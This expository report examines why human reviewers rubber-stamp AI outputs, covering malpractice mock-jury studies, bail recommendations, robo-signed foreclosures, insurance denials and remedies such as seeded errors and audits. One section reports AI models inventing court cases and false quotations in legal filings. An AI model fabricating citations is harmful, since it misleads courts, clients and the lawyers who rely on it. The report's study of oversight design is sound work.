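The radiologist made the same mistake in every scenario. Participants were much more likely to find the radiologist at fault when the AI had flagged the problem than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, they were slightly more lenient than when there was no AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Bernstein, quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), concludes that missing a problem that AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

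These verdicts make it safer for a radiologist to agree with an alarm than to reject it. A radiologist who rejects 100 alarms and is wrong once may be sued over that case, and the jury may hear nothing about the 99 false alarms. Telling participants how often the AI's alarms are false helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case, but less in the cancer case.

A radiologist who is 99.9% sure that an alarm is false may still order another scan. If the scan costs $500, doing this every time costs $500,000 for each real problem found, and many healthy patients wait for results. The radiologist does not pay for the scans, and is much less likely to be sued over an unnecessary scan than over a missed cancer.

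Different compensation rules might change this. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists often rejected even the AI's strongest warnings. Swedish patients can get compensation for avoidable injuries from an insurance scheme without proving that a doctor was careless. Radiologists there may therefore worry less about rejecting a warning, though the trial did not test this.

The same team later examined whether a radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In the brain bleed case, 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, even though the radiologist still missed the bleed. If real jurors react this way, a hospital could reduce its legal risk by recording a second reading, even a hasty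 one. According to AJMC (2026), a second reading might not protect the radiologist when AI also misses the problem.

### Accepting or rejecting advice on treatment

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied treatment instead of diagnosis. Each member of a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which an AI recommended a drug dose and the patient later came to harm. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

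Doctors who accepted AI advice to give the standard dose faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. But when the AI recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose gained no similar protection, as Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* explains. Participants rated the doctor's conduct on a scale, so the results don't include a percentage who found fault that could be compared with the radiology results.

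*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* reports a repeat of the experiment and explains the pattern. People considered a decision more reasonable if it followed standard practice, and also if it followed the AI's advice. A doctor who accepts standard advice does both, and one who rejects it does neither. When the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor can follow only one of the two, and American participants judged either choice about equally reasonable. German doctors showed the same pattern but were more lenient overall and gave more weight to the AI's advice.

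A doctor who rejects the usual treatment because it seems wrong for a particular patient therefore takes a bigger legal risk if the AI recommended that treatment. Doctors seem to have more freedom when the AI departs from standard practice. There is also less reason to fear that juries will punish any doctor who tries an unusual treatment that an AI suggests.

The participants in these experiments read short descriptions and faced no real patient. A real jury hears expert witnesses, discusses the case and knows that its verdict will cost someone money. Tobia said in a statement quoted by DOTmed that many such cases would never reach a jury. Most malpractice claims end in a settlement or without payment, and insurance usually covers what a doctor owes.

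Most patients harmed by negligence never make a claim. Localio and colleagues (1991) studied New York hospital records from 1984 and identified 280 patients injured by negligent care. Only 8 had filed malpractice claims, or about 1.5% after statistical weighting. If errors in AI-assisted care lead to claims at a similar rate, the gap between a 50% and a 73% chance of losing matters in very few cases. Doctors may still react strongly if they overestimate the risk or dread being sued.

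*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article in which Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. There are still too few outcomes to compare with the mock verdicts.

### Judges who can share the blame

The best evidence that recommendations change real decisions by shifting blame comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. After an arrest, a court official phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. The judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits another crime, but will seldom be proved wrong for keeping a harmless person in jail, much as a bank is seldom proved wrong for refusing a good borrower.

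A checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for the risk of a new arrest or a missed court date. Officials could tell the judge whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. From June 2011, a state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". The checklist did not change, so Albright could estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the prediction in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025).

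In Albright's model, a judge weighs the trouble that each decision might cause the judge personally. Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of reoffending, and the judge would suffer 100 points of damage if blamed for the release. The expected damage from release is then 10 points. If jailing the defendant would do the judge 6 points of damage, the judge requires money bail. If the legislature that recommended release would take half of the blame, the expected damage from release falls to 5 points and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge still estimates the risk at 10%.

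Albright examined about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013. Before the change, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After the recommendation was introduced, that share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, release without money bail rose by about 6 points from a base of 16%.

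The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases before the law. After adjusting for this, she attributes a 30% to 40% increase near the cutoff to the recommendation itself. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low-risk, so new information probably doesn't explain the rise.

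The results are consistent with judges fearing blame less, but Albright could not observe that fear directly. Some judges may instead have respected the legislature's wishes. A company's AI lacks the authority of a state law, so a loan officer who follows the AI may get less protection from blame.

Letting reviewers blame a recommendation can correct a bias in their incentives or make it worse, depending on which decision the recommendation excuses. Kentucky's judges had more reason to be strict than lenient, and the recommendation partly offset this. An insurer's reviewer who can blame the software for a refusal has even more reason to refuse, because refusing already costs the insurer least.

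### Robo-signed foreclosures

In about half of American states, a lender must go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying. During the housing crisis, lenders supported these cases with affidavits in which employees swore that they had personal knowledge of the loan. Lying in an affidavit is a crime, so these affidavits are a useful test of whether a severe personal penalty makes people read what they sign.

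Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute if he did nothing else. In 2010 Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering to help homeowners in Maine, questioned him under oath on behalf of Nicolle Bradbury, who was about to lose her house. Stephan admitted that he had not read most of what he swore to and had not signed in front of the notary. GMAC soon suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large banks also halted foreclosures.

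The affidavits had worked for years because most borrowers never went to court to contest them. The threat of prosecution meant little to the people signing them, because their employers had organised the work as a routine that nobody questioned. The banks argued that nearly all the borrowers were behind on their payments. That may be true, but the affidavits could not show which borrowers were not.

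In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was debt reduction and other help for borrowers. People who had lost their homes received about $1,500 each, without having to prove that the foreclosure was wrong. One executive, Lorraine Brown, was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013. She ran DocX, a company whose staff forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents.

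The settlement also required the banks to ensure that people who signed affidavits had reviewed the records, to employ enough trained staff, and to stop paying volume-based incentives that encouraged undue haste. The authorities thus treated unread signatures as a problem of staffing and pay that employers, rather than signers, could fix.

### Invented citations in court

AI models sometimes invent court decisions or attribute false quotations to real ones. Lawyers who use AI to write briefs face stronger pressure to check for these errors than almost any other reviewer. The lawyer who signs the brief is personally responsible for it, the opponent gains from exposing an error, and anyone with a legal database can look up a case within minutes.

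Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. He had found 2,334 such decisions worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI.

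Part of the decline may not be real, because courts rule months after a filing and recent decisions take time to reach the database. In February 2026, Elrod, the chief judge of the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was still getting worse. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, more than some earlier models. GPT-5.1 is now old, so the decline could still be due to newer models that invent fewer citations.

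Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill, which sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026. Only 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Courts also differ in severity. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that reminded a lawyer to take care, although one judge wanted to sanction the lawyer.

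Fines of this size may be too small to make lawyers check their citations, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, and checking each takes five minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $500 in total. If 10% of unchecked briefs contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those and fine 27% of the lawyers they catch, a $3,000 fine adds only about $40 to the expected cost of not checking. Checking would save the lawyer money only if being caught cost more than about $10,000 in total. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension may well cost that much, but a lawyer who thinks the AI never invents cases will not take them into account.

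Lack of time matters too. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She points to heavy caseloads and thin support. Small firms are common in the profession, so the figure doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless. Half of the firms were solo practices, where the lawyer chooses the software, reviews its output and has no boss. These lawyers also filed briefs without checking them, and they can't have been taking the blame for an employer's quota.

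At larger firms, the person who signs may rely on someone else to check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and left citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The opponents found fabricated quotations. His first correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports another Delaware case, in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute.

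In 2024, the appeals court in *Fletcher* considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI text, but decided that existing duties were enough. In February 2026, it fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and that only she had signed. It did so partly because she had been evasive about using AI. A lawyer could have signed the proposed certificate, too, without reading the brief.

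Self-represented people account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill's count. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) observes that they often lack access to commercial legal databases and may not know that AI can invent cases. Fines do little to help people who are unable to check their citations.

Even this unusually visible record includes only errors that somebody noticed and a judge discussed. Some opponents do not check either, and judges have begun to criticise them for it. False quotations from real cases, which Elrod says are now common, are harder to spot than cases that do not exist. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs contain errors that no one challenged, so the number of decisions cannot be used to calculate the share of errors that lawyers catch.

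### Limits on damages from employer health plans

When an insurer wrongly refuses to cover a treatment, the patient's losses may far exceed the treatment's price. Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer, and a 1974 federal law known as ERISA governs most of these plans. Under ERISA, a patient can sue for the benefit the plan owed, and the court may also award legal fees. The patient generally cannot recover punitive damages or damages for pain, lost earnings or a worsened illness. ERISA also overrides most state laws that would allow such damages.

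Juan Davila's doctor prescribed the painkiller Vioxx for arthritis, but his insurer, Aetna, wanted him to try a cheaper drug first. He took the cheaper drug and was hospitalized with internal bleeding. Davila sued under a Texas law that required insurers to take ordinary care in medical decisions. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that ERISA, the federal law governing employee benefit plans, blocked the claim, without deciding whether Aetna had been careless.

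Suppose a plan wrongly refuses a $10,000 treatment and the patient suffers $200,000 of harm. If one patient in ten sues and wins the cost of the treatment, the plan pays an average of $1,000 per refusal and saves $9,000, leaving aside legal costs. Even if every patient sued and won, the plan would pay only the $10,000 it already owed. Patients therefore bear almost all of the loss from a wrong refusal, however long a doctor spends reviewing the case.

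The limits exist because Congress wanted employers to offer benefits voluntarily and to follow one set of rules across the country. Large damages would raise premiums, and some employers might offer less coverage. But the law could make a plan pay more for a refusal signed without review than for an honest mistake, so that most of the cost would fall on the worst conduct.

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal to regulate the software instead of the health plans. Oliva's model law would require a vendor to prove to a specialised state office that its algorithm was sound before selling it for coverage decisions, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. Patients would get enough information to appeal and could sue under the law. Oliva hopes that courts would treat the law as ordinary product regulation, which ERISA does not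 override.

Oliva concedes that courts might disagree. In that case, Monahan writes, the law could still cover other kinds of insurance but not self-insured employer plans, where the employer pays claims itself. Most American workers with employer coverage belong to such plans. The proposal focuses on vendors, so courts would have to decide how it applies to an insurer that writes its own list of claims to refuse, as Cigna did. Testing could reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but the reviewers' employer could still give them too little time to catch the rest.

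### Europe's new rules for AI suppliers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue the supplier. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence. If the supplier refuses, or if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm.

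The directive also limits a supplier's ability to avoid liability by blaming the reviewer. If a defective AI misses a tumour and a careless radiologist signs its report, the supplier still owes the patient full compensation, though it may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The patient does not have to work out how much of the harm each of them caused. But a radiologist's mistake does not by itself prove that the AI was defective, and an AI that misses one tumour in a thousand may still be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

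The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. A patient harmed by a diagnostic tool may therefore have a claim, but someone wrongly refused a loan or a shopkeeper who loses sales because a platform closed their account generally does not. They may be able to claim compensation under the GDPR, but they would have to prove that a company broke the regulation and that this caused the harm. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

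## Tests of ways to make reviewers check

Liability can give a firm a reason to want careful review, but someone still has to get reviewers to check. In the economic model, checking a case pays the reviewer when

*p* × *q* × (*d* × *F* − *h*) > the reviewer's cost of effort

Here *p* is the AI's error rate and *q* is the chance that a reviewer who checks will catch an error. A missed error is discovered with probability *d*, in which case the reviewer loses *F*, and *h* is the trouble an override causes. A remedy has to change at least one of these terms or raise *s*, the share of the loss the firm bears.

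### False threats in airport baggage

A seeded error is a known mistake that an employer places among real cases to test whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines can project a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, and the software records whether the screener spots it. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, screeners immediately get a message showing whether they caught or missed the false threat. If they raise an alarm when the software projected nothing, they get a different message, so they know the object may be real.

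The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

Some baggage screeners review a machine's output much as an insurer's doctor does. The CTX 5000 scanner automatically flags possible explosives, and screeners have to distinguish real threats from harmless bags that set it off. Maguire and Dunn explain this in a plan for testing projected threats on that machine.

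Seeding raises the error rate *p* that the reviewer sees, which should weaken the prevalence effect, and the employer is certain to find out when the reviewer misses a seeded case. If an AI errs in 2% of cases and the employer seeds another 5%, the reviewer meets an error in about 7% of cases, which may be too few to change habits. In the experiment with users of a medical labelling app, misses fell when half of the test images showed cancerous cells.

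Seeded errors can measure reviewers' attention without sustaining it. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, cites a study of airport screeners whose detection of projected fake threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Seeding a few errors at the start of a shift may not help either. Beck and colleagues showed participants three AI answers before the seven that counted. Those three were wrong for half of the participants and right for the other half, which made no difference to how many later errors they caught. However, the participants received no feedback on the first three answers, whereas airport screeners do get feedback on projected threats.

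Reviewers who recognise the planted errors can catch all of them and ignore everything else. When screeners rated a representative sample of projected threats, they saw artefacts in 24% and unrealistic scenes in 26%. A bank or insurer could easily plant a swapped digit but would find it hard to plant a plausible misreading of a rule. It could reuse mistakes found in earlier appeals and audits, with names and dates changed.

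A refusal planted in an insurance queue as a test could reach a patient, unlike the false bomb, which exists only on the screener's screen. The software therefore has to block the decision and restore the original recommendation before the insurer sends anything out. Using invented patients avoids this danger, although a reviewer may notice that these patients have no history with the insurer.

### What a seeded catch would cost

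Suppose an insurer's reviewer sees 40 cases a day, two of them seeded with errors. Over 60 working days, the reviewer sees 120 seeded errors. If the reviewer catches 84 of them, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 78%. This is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to rank two colleagues who catch 65% and 70%. Rechecking 120 ordinary approvals would provide much less information about the catch rate. If the AI errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, fewer than one of the 120 approvals would be wrong on average.

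Now suppose that checking costs the reviewer $25 a case and that the employer rewards only seeded catches. One case in 20 contains a seed, and a check finds it 70% of the time, so the reward must be about $714 per catch:

25 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7) ≈ 714

A reviewer who checks all 40 cases then earns an average of $1,000 a day in rewards, which just covers the cost of checking. This amount does not rise as the AI improves, unlike the accuracy bonus in the earlier example.

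But $25 is the price of ten minutes of a doctor's time. If the insurer already pays a salary for those ten minutes, a $714 reward pays for them twice. The reward only has to overcome the reviewer's reluctance to read carefully. If an extra $3 a case would do that, a reward of about $86 per seed is enough, which comes to $120 a day.

An audit may be cheaper still, because it can reveal that a reviewer didn't read a file even when the AI was right. A colleague could pick two of the day's 40 cases and ask the reviewer to show which documents support each decision. A reviewer who skips a case saves $3 worth of effort and has a 5% chance of being asked about it, so skipping is not worthwhile if being caught is worse than losing $60. Two rechecks at $25 each cost $50 a day. The audit shows whether the reviewer read the file, but not whether they can recognise a subtle mistake.

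Large rewards also encourage false alarms. A reviewer who objected to all 40 cases without reading any would collect about $1,430 a day. A charge of about $38 for each false alarm would cancel the gain, but someone would have to examine every objection to identify the false ones. The charge would also discourage honest reviewers from raising doubtful cases.

### Bonuses for independent judgment

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why even a rational, well-informed person may follow an AI too often. In their model, the person accepts the AI's answer without solving the case when

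AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and solving the case takes effort worth 2 pence. The last term is then one third, so someone who would be right 80% of the time accepts the answer of an AI that is right only half the time.

The researchers tested two bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's answer or classify the photograph themselves. All three pay schemes had the same maximum payout.

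| | Ordinary pay | Bonus on every case | Bonus when AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving it correctly oneself | 0 | 3p | 6p, on some cases |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

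The bonus on every case made people look independent without making them more accurate, so an employer that counted "independent" decisions would have thought the scheme a success. Participants chose to solve a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway at a rate of 45%, compared with 17% under ordinary pay. Some of these answers were honest agreement, but several participants wrote that they did it to collect the bonus.

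The targeted bonus worked better because it directed effort to photographs where a person could help. It also slowed people down, so they classified only about 15 photographs correctly in the five minutes, compared with about 16 under ordinary pay. It would therefore suit a moderator with a queue less well than an insurer that can allow more time. The gain in overall accuracy was small, and nobody's job depended on the result.

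Bonuses raise *F*, the reviewer's personal stake in being right. They made Indian loan officers more selective, but the small prize in the emissions experiment had no effect.

### Deciding before the AI does

If reviewers have to record a decision before they see the AI's answer, they have to form their own view. This protects *q*, but reviewers then do much of the work that the AI was supposed to save them. Where the AI drafts a long report, deciding first may mean writing most of it.

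The field evidence comes from the Colombian bank, whose loan committees settled more cases when they knew a score was about to appear. This evidence does not show that they caught more errors in the score. In Dong and colleagues' experiment with educational videos, raters scored each video before seeing the AI's score. They then changed only 21% of their ratings when the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% when it was right. Making a judgment first can protect people from bad advice but also make them ignore good advice.

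In another arrangement, a person and an AI judge each case separately, so nobody has to weigh the AI's advice. If they disagree, a second person decides. Across ten datasets, including medical diagnoses and misinformation, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, because people were poor at telling good advice from bad. The employer pays for a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree.

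Reviewers who must answer before seeing the AI's decision can get around the rule by entering "approve" every time and changing the answer when the AI disagrees. Seeded cases would expose this if the software kept the first answers, because those answers would be no more accurate on the seeded cases than on the others.

### Prompts that force a pause

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. One design made people wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, one showed it only if they asked, and one made them decide before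 seeing it.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with a forced pause | 27% | 57% |

The pause more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting. Participants found the forced designs more complex, and they tended to give the lowest ratings for liking and trust to the designs that best protected them from the AI's errors.

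Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the pause also made people reject some good suggestions. Accuracy on the meals where the AI was right, calculated from the table, fell from about 72% to 67%. If that drop is not due to chance, the pause would improve accuracy only when the AI errs in more than about a fifth of cases. A bank whose system errs in 2% of cases would lose accuracy if it used the pause for every decision, though it might still use one for refusals with serious consequences.

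The effect of a prompt also depends on what it asks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and added no mental load. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a firm that chose its prompts by asking staff might choose the wrong one.

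Prompts are cheap to install, but the time they take adds up in a large queue. A 30-second pause on each of 40 cases a day takes 20 minutes. Reviewers can look at something else during the pause, and they come to ignore frequent warnings. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions worsen automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

### Having to justify a decision

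Accountability raises *d* × *F*, because the reviewer expects someone to ask about the decision and think less of a careless answer. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid.

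*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar test with 52 students, who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but there was no such difference among students who were accountable.

Professionals responded differently. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator, telling the pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes, but the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and these pilots may differ in other ways. Still, telling doctors or pilots that they are accountable may have little effect when they already risk losing their licences.

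The effect of holding reviewers accountable depends on what they have to account for. A manager who asks only about slow cases holds reviewers accountable for speed, much as naviHealth set case managers targets for the length of patients' stays. Written justifications are also easy to copy from one file to the next. A short conversation about a few randomly chosen cases is harder to prepare for and takes less time than writing a paragraph about each one.

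### Sending only uncertain cases to people

An employer can also stop asking people to check cases in which they are unlikely to help. The remaining cases have a higher *p*, so each check is worth more. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with statements from Wikipedia, some of them false. First, about 1,500 Americans judged statements with the help of an AI's estimate of the chance that each was true. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, used the results to decide which cases to automate, and then tested the resulting policies on 2,000 other people.

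The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The table shows the results for the second group, with human time averaged over all statements, including those nobody read.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
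| AI if confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The best policy sent a statement to a person only if the AI gave it a 33% to 69% chance of being true. This was more accurate than reviewing every statement and took less than half the time. Outside that range, people too often overruled the AI when it was right, mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings. Of the statements that participants in the first group called definitely false, 29% were true.

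Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if people responded in the same way to estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. Accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people decided every case with its help, but rise to 86.7% if they decided only the 13.9% of cases in which the model was unsure. When the researchers rechecked 20 of the model's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

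This remedy cannot catch confident errors, because nobody reviews them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, more than half of the remaining apparent errors would be among the statements that it classified alone. A vendor that exaggerates its system's confidence, or a firm that narrows the range to save money, makes the problem worse, and the review queue doesn't show it. Laws that require a clinician to review every medical denial also rule out automating those in which the system is confident.

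People may need help with the uncertain cases they are given. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, and the AI was wrong in 76 of them. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5 points, which could be due to chance.

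The Swedish MASAI trial used a milder version of this idea in real screening. The AI determined how many radiologists read each scan but never cleared a scan by itself.

### Audits that the reviewed firm does not control

A random audit raises *d* for every case, including those that no person would otherwise see because the AI was confident. The auditor should decide without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer concluded. Otherwise the audit will mostly measure agreement, as the quality scores at Facebook's contractors did. Auditing one case in 20 adds about 5% to the cost of review if each recheck takes as long as the original check.

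A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the auditor's own incentives matter as much. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

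The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of the repeated measurements alone. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgment about medical necessity. But when an insurer employs both the doctor who signs a denial and the colleague who audits it, the arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat. The two may be lenient with each other, particularly if they later swap roles.

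### Charging firms for overturned decisions

Charging a firm for each decision that an outside body reverses raises *s*, the firm's share of the loss, and lets the firm decide how to avoid mistakes. Weak versions of this charge already exist. Companies in Medicare's WISeR programme lose their payment for a denial if the patient successfully appeals it. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that loses before a certified dispute body must pay the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses.

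The charge has to be very large if few people appeal. Suppose a wrong refusal causes $10,000 of harm, patients appeal 12% of wrong refusals, and they win 80% of those appeals. The insurer would have to pay about $104,000 per reversal for its expected charge per wrong refusal to equal the harm. It could then halve its bill without correcting any decisions by halving the number of appeals, for example by hiding the form or asking for more paperwork. It might also settle strong cases privately so that they don't count as reversals.

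A regulator can remove this temptation by basing the charge on a random sample of all refusals. If inspectors examined 400 of 100,000 refusals and found that 13% were wrong, they could estimate the true share to within about 3 percentage points, and the regulator could charge the insurer for roughly 13,000 errors. At $200 a case, the inspection would cost $80,000. Medicare already uses this method to recover overpayments. Its contractors can examine a sample of a doctor's claims and demand repayment of the estimated total.

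### Caps, protection and publicity

A caseload cap gives reviewers more time, which raises the highest *q* they can reach. Patent examination and the limit on cervical smears provide field evidence, but neither involved AI advice, and laboratories had reason to treat the smear limit as a target. In the earlier example, one doctor with 200 cases a day had 2.4 minutes for each and could catch 25% of errors. A limit of 48 cases per doctor would raise that to 70% but require about 3.2 more doctors, at a cost of roughly $3,800 a day. If the AI errs in 2% of cases, the doctors would catch 1.8 more errors a day, at about $2,100 each. If an error costs a patient $10,000, the cap is well worth the money, provided the doctors use the extra time to check.

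Protecting staff who override lowers *h* and costs an employer very little. Even under the Platform Work Directive, though, a manager can give an inconvenient reviewer worse shifts and cite another reason. Protection also gives reviewers no reason to look for errors. In the earlier example of a reviewer with a 5% chance of being found out, removing the $30 of trouble from each override raises the value of a check from 98 cents to $1.40, which would persuade few people to read for ten minutes.

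Publishing review times and catch rates could raise both *s* and *d*, because customers, journalists and regulators could compare firms. The figures have to measure how carefully reviewers check. Since 2026, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to publish how often they deny prior authorization requests and how long a decision takes on average. That time runs from request to decision, so an insurer can improve its average by letting doctors sign faster.

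Publishing results can also change which cases people accept. New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients in the 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found that surgeons and hospitals then shifted operations towards healthier patients, and that sicker patients fared worse. Similarly, an insurer that had to publish the share of planted errors its reviewers caught could plant easy ones, and one that had to publish review times could let reviewers leave files open while they were away. An outside body would therefore have to choose the planted errors and check the logs.

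### Remedies that depend on each other

The table compares the remedies. "Field" means that someone has used or tested the remedy in real work, though often without AI.

| Remedy | Term | Evidence | Cost | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | *p*, *d* | Field: airports | Moderate | Recognise the seeds |
| Rewards for errors found | *F* | Laboratory, mixed results | High if errors are rare | Object to everything |
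| Deciding first | *q* | Field: one bank; laboratory | High | Enter a placeholder |
| Forced pause | *q* | Laboratory | Low per case | Wait it out |
| Accountability for accuracy | *d*, *F* | Laboratory, mixed results | Low | Paste in a standard reason |
| Only uncertain cases to people | *p* | Laboratory; milder version in screening | Saves money | Overstate the AI's confidence |
| Independent random audit | *d* | Field: pollution control | Moderate | Choose a friendly auditor |
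| Charge for overturned decisions | *s* | Rules in force; sampling for wrong refusals proposed | Low to run | Discourage appeals |
| Caseload cap | *q* | Field: patents, cervical smears | High | Redefine a case |
| Protection for overrides | *h* | Rule in force for platform work | Low | Punish under another pretext |
| Publication | *s*, *d* | Field: surgery; proposed for catch rates | Low | Choose easy cases |

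Several remedies achieve little alone because the terms are multiplied together. The same reviewer loses the equivalent of $2,000 when someone discovers a missed error and the equivalent of $30 in trouble for an override. The AI errs in 2% of cases, and ten minutes of careful reading takes effort worth $3 to the reviewer. The table shows the catch rate if the reviewer checks only when it is personally worthwhile.

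| Chance that a missed error comes to light | 2.4 minutes per case | Ten minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 25%, after audits | 25% | 70% |

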